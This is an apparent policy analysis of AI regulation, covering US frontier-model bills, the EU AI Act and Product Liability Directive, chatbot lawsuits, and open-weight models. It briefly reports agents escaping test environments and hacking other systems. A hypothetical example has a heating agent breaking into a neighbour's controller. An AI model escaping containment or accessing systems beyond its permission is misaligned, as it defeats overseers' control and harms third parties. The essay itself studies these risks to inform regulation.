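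The politics of state AI law have changed quickly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and their July bill would have stopped states from adding rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara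 Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants her state, Utah, to have room to act.

### Who should do the testing

Commenting on an earlier proposal to require testing before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the requirement will have little force until CAISI has the staff and tools to examine every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry, which would first have to be built.

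Private testers also have the conflict of interest that Langenbucher found among financial auditors. If five developers of equal size shared one auditor, each would supply a fifth of its income. The July version of FRONTIER tried to deal with this by requiring each of the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could inspect unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk.

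The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier that kept quiet to please one client would therefore risk losing the fees from all five. How well this deters verifiers depends largely on whether the regulator finds out before there is a disaster. The SI Force's deadline falls before any such licensing exists, so no statute yet defines which auditors count as independent.

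### What the government would have to show

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the June order on Fable 5, and the Commerce Department published no evidence. Under the procedure in the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident also had to involve a weapon, a serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

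A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Among federal officials, only the Secretary could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and only through this procedure. A letter under export law, like the one Howard Lutnick sent in June, would need a different justification.

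The June order probably would not have met this standard, because officials would have had to connect the software flaws and exploit code in Amazon's report to a billion dollars of damage. But Anthropic's reply that other models could find the same flaws would have been weaker under the bill than it sounds, because the bill excludes risks from public information only if people can get that information from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The Biden administration's diffusion rule took the opposite approach and exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model.

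A developer that ignored an emergency order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with annualised revenue of $20 billion, which OpenAI had passed by the end of 2025, takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than a fifth of its daily revenue. The threat of prosecution for wilful violations might matter more to its executives.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic had good reason to want limits on the power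 used to withdraw its two best models, but it had also said that the government should be able to block dangerous ones.

### Open weights in the American bills

FRONTIER's July text counts publishing a model's weights as releasing the model, and gives it as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. A developer covered by the bill could not have treated publication as a continuation of the hosted release, because it would be giving up the ability to monitor users or shut down the model.

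The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold, so it was probably exempt. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, more of the dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

MONITOR's approval and SAFE's tests would also have to come before publication. After that, an emergency order could reach American hosts but not downloaded copies.

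### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union has already given the European Commission such powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test the models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

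The EU's AI Act exempts providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

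By the earlier estimate, K3 would have passed the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, less than half the number Alibaba reported for Qwen3. K3's licence may also disqualify it from the open-source allowance, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open-source if some commercial users need separate permission. Moonshot therefore probably has the same duties in Europe as OpenAI. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is below the threshold.

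The Commission's first targets are likely to be American. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over a model during pre-sale testing, which is when these agents escaped.

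The Commission may not hear about every incident either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines how much the duty to report depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software for programmers. It has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute recommends a broader reading of the duty and better incentives to report voluntarily. Without reports, the Commission has to learn of incidents from the victims or the press.

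### A ban on one kind of app

Another European rule applies to applications rather than models. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act lists both as prohibited practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

Curl and Rozenshtein argued that authorities can act early in the supply chain only against harms that anyone can recognise without context. An image model can draw a nude for an art student or for a blackmailer, and its developer can't easily tell which. A nudification app's purpose is clear from its advertisements, so regulators don't need to know how much computation its model took to train, or whether the app maker rents a closed model or has downloaded an open one. App stores can remove the app, and payment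 companies can refuse to serve it, as Civitai's card processor did to Civitai, though far less precisely.

The ban will be least effective against someone who runs an image model at home and sells nothing. It should still deter many people, since most who would tap a button in an app won't install a model, find an add-on and learn to use them. Goldsmith and Wu similarly argued that controls on the early internet worked without stopping the most determined users.

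### Europe's new law on defective software

The AI Act penalizes companies but doesn't provide compensation, which an injured person in the EU can seek under the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces left courts unsure whether software was a product. The new one counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

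The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Even this can be difficult to prove with AI, so a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

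Several parties may have to answer, in this order:

1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a component whose defect made the product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and sells it again counts as its manufacturer.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable.
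3. If the injured person can't find any of these, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.
4. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it presents the product in a way that makes an average consumer think the marketplace is the seller.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes such a program is not liable to people who download it. If a company builds the program into something it sells, the company is liable for the program's defects.

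Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can recover for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property and for lost data. They cannot recover for property or data used only for work, or for purely financial losses, such as money an agent wastes on the wrong plane ticket. Business customers must therefore rely on their contracts or on national negligence law to recover most losses caused by a bad agent.

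### Chatbots in American courts

American law has no equivalent for AI, so judges have been adapting older rules. Section 230, which Congress passed after the Prodigy ruling, protects a service from liability for information that comes from somebody else. The developer of a chatbot has a weak claim to this protection, because its own model composes the answers. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the provision, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. The developer's claim might be stronger if the chatbot repeats another person's restaurant review word for word.

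A claimant who gets past Section 230 still needs a legal basis for holding the developer liable. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and took his own life. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Garcia's product liability claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage she declined to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the Constitution. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test Conway's reasoning.

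OpenAI won a different kind of case in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court found that the journalist had not believed it, that OpenAI warned users about errors and that Walters had not shown negligence. Courts can evidently differ on whether to treat a chatbot's mistakes as a defect or a known limitation, though the two cases involved very different harms.

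The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, cites such inconsistency in a model bill for state legislatures. The institute argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the training data, test results and controls, yet they use contracts to pass liability on to the businesses that buy from them. A summary of a second model bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers, so that a victim need not prove carelessness, and would void contracts that shift the cost to others. Both bills would work better for hosted models than for downloaded ones, because developers no longer have any controls over a model once it has been downloaded.

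### A burst pipe

An example shows how these rules divide liability. Suppose a six-person firm in Ghent sells an agent that manages household heating. It has fine-tuned an open-weight model from a Chinese company and runs it on servers rented from Amazon. On a freezing night in January 2027, the agent tries to lower a customer's heating costs. It gets into the neighbour's controller, which still has its factory password, and switches off her heating as well, causing a pipe to burst.

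| The neighbour's loss | Amount | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture and floors | €20,000 | Yes |
| Recovering family photographs from a wet hard drive | €800 | Yes |
| A computer she used only for her design business | €2,000 | No |
| Orders lost with the files on that computer | €6,000 | No |

She can claim €20,800 under the directive, even though she never bought the agent. For the other €8,000 she would have to rely on ordinary Belgian law, and would probably have to prove that the firm was careless.

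The Ghent firm is the manufacturer, so it owes her the €20,800. It can't avoid liability by blaming the Chinese model, because the directive makes it responsible for the components it chose. If it refuses to produce the agent's logs, the court will presume a defect. But the directive doesn't require the firm to carry insurance. If it has none and only €10,000 in the bank, she will get less than half of what it owes her.

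She could also sue the Chinese developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The developer would reply that the firm's fine-tuning caused the fault, and perhaps that it had published the model as free software outside any commercial activity. The second defence is uncertain for a company such as Moonshot, which gives away weights but sells access to the hosted model. Even if she won, she might have to collect the money in China. A downloaded file usually has no importer to sue instead, and the firm that brought this one into Europe is already the main defendant. If the developer has an authorised representative in the EU, that would help her.

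Amazon rented out servers that worked properly, so it supplied nothing defective. Hugging Face, if the firm got the model there, did not sell the neighbour anything or present itself as the agent's maker. Neither company is likely to owe her anything, though both could easily pay.

If the same accident happened in Chicago after SAFE became law, the developer could be liable. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and switching off a neighbour's heating fits that description well.

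| Party | EU directive | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm | Liable as manufacturer | Liable only if its fine-tuning makes it the developer of a frontier model; state law applies anyway |
| Chinese developer | Liable if its model was defective and no exemption applies | Liable if the model is a frontier model and still counts as the developer's own after fine-tuning |
| Amazon | Not for renting out working servers | Not for renting out working servers |
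| Model hub | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The bill concerns frontier models, and a heating agent would probably run on a much smaller model. In that case SAFE would not help the neighbour, who would have to sue the small firm under Illinois law. If the firm had used a frontier model from China, she would have a stronger claim against the developer but the same trouble collecting damages.

The result changes if the firm builds its agent on Claude through Anthropic's API. In Ghent, the neighbour could claim the full €20,800 from Anthropic if a defect in Claude caused the accident, and Anthropic has the money and does business in Europe. In Chicago, SAFE's rule would also assign liability to Anthropic. Anthropic would probably have a log of the agent's requests, though only for a limited time. So liability, like monitoring, works best when a provider hosts the model. This gives small firms a reason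 to choose hosted models, which legislators may not intend, because a firm that uses a cheap open-weight model must pay for its mistakes alone, though a firm with no assets to lose may not care.

### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 set off a debate in Washington about whether Americans should be free to use Chinese models. After the Trump administration considered a ban or limits, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, and most of the industry signed. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reports that the three leading American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after coverage had turned to their absence, but Anthropic did not.

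The signatures are weak evidence about safety, since the companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, loses customers to open models. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the company wanted to forbid everything that makes open models good. Others similarly argue that licensing in general would end open releases, even if the rules didn't mention them.

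MONITOR's effect on open-weight models will depend largely on the conditions its regulator attaches to approval. A developer can test an open-weight model for its worst possible use before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A rule that requires such a test and sets a limit on dangerous abilities would let many open models through. But no open model could meet a rule that requires the developer to watch for misuse, suspend users or withdraw a faulty version, because nobody can do those things to a file on a stranger's computer.

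An American licence would bind American developers first. Z.ai and Moonshot could keep publishing models from China, and Americans could keep downloading them, so the United States might lose its own open models and keep the foreign ones. Opponents of licensing see this as a reason not to require a licence. Supporters can answer that a model dangerous enough to fail a reasonable test should not be public, even if another developer publishes a similar one a few months later, because defenders can use those months to fix their systems.

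The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a safe harbour, a rule that shields a developer from liability if it meets certain conditions. This would reassure a university or a small company that wants to publish a model but could not survive a lawsuit. However, people like the neighbour in Ghent could not recover damages from a developer that met the conditions. A safe harbour makes most sense where its conditions prevent the harm, for instance by requiring the tests that OpenAI ran. The Future of Life Institute's proposal of strict liability would do the opposite, making the developer pay however careful it had been.

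Another problem with Europe's lighter duties for open models is deciding how open a model must be to qualify. Tori Qiu, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues studied this mathematically in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025). In their analysis, one company builds a general-purpose model and decides how open to make it, and a second company fine-tunes it for a special purpose. The regulator sets an openness threshold and penalises developers that fall below it. The penalty can represent the cost of the extra duties that closed models have under the AI Act.

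Suppose those duties cost a developer €5 million, and publishing its model's weights would cost it €3 million in lost sales. If publishing the weights is enough for an exemption, the developer publishes them. If the regulator also requires the training data, and disclosing that would cost another €20 million, the developer keeps everything closed and pays for the duties, so the stricter definition produces less openness. Only a penalty above the combined €23 million would change the developer's mind, and it might also persuade the developer to stay out of Europe.

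Qiu and colleagues find that the more effective policy depends on how well the general-purpose model performs before fine-tuning. At some levels of performance, a higher penalty changes what the developer does, and at others, changing the threshold matters more. One fixed definition is therefore unlikely to suit both a small research model and K3. Because the study examines the incentive to open a model and leaves out the harm that misuse might cause, a government can use it to work out how to encourage openness, but not to decide whether to do so.

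Joe Khawam argues for export controls at selected chokepoints. The download is the worst point at which to control an open-weight model, because copies are free and one leak is enough to defeat the control. The chips and the companies that host the largest models are better points. A host in Virginia that serves K3 to paying customers has servers and a bank account that a court can reach, and if it is large, it also needs a contract with Moonshot. An American order could stop it within a day. Its customers would then have to find a foreign host or rent their own servers, which costs more and takes some skill.
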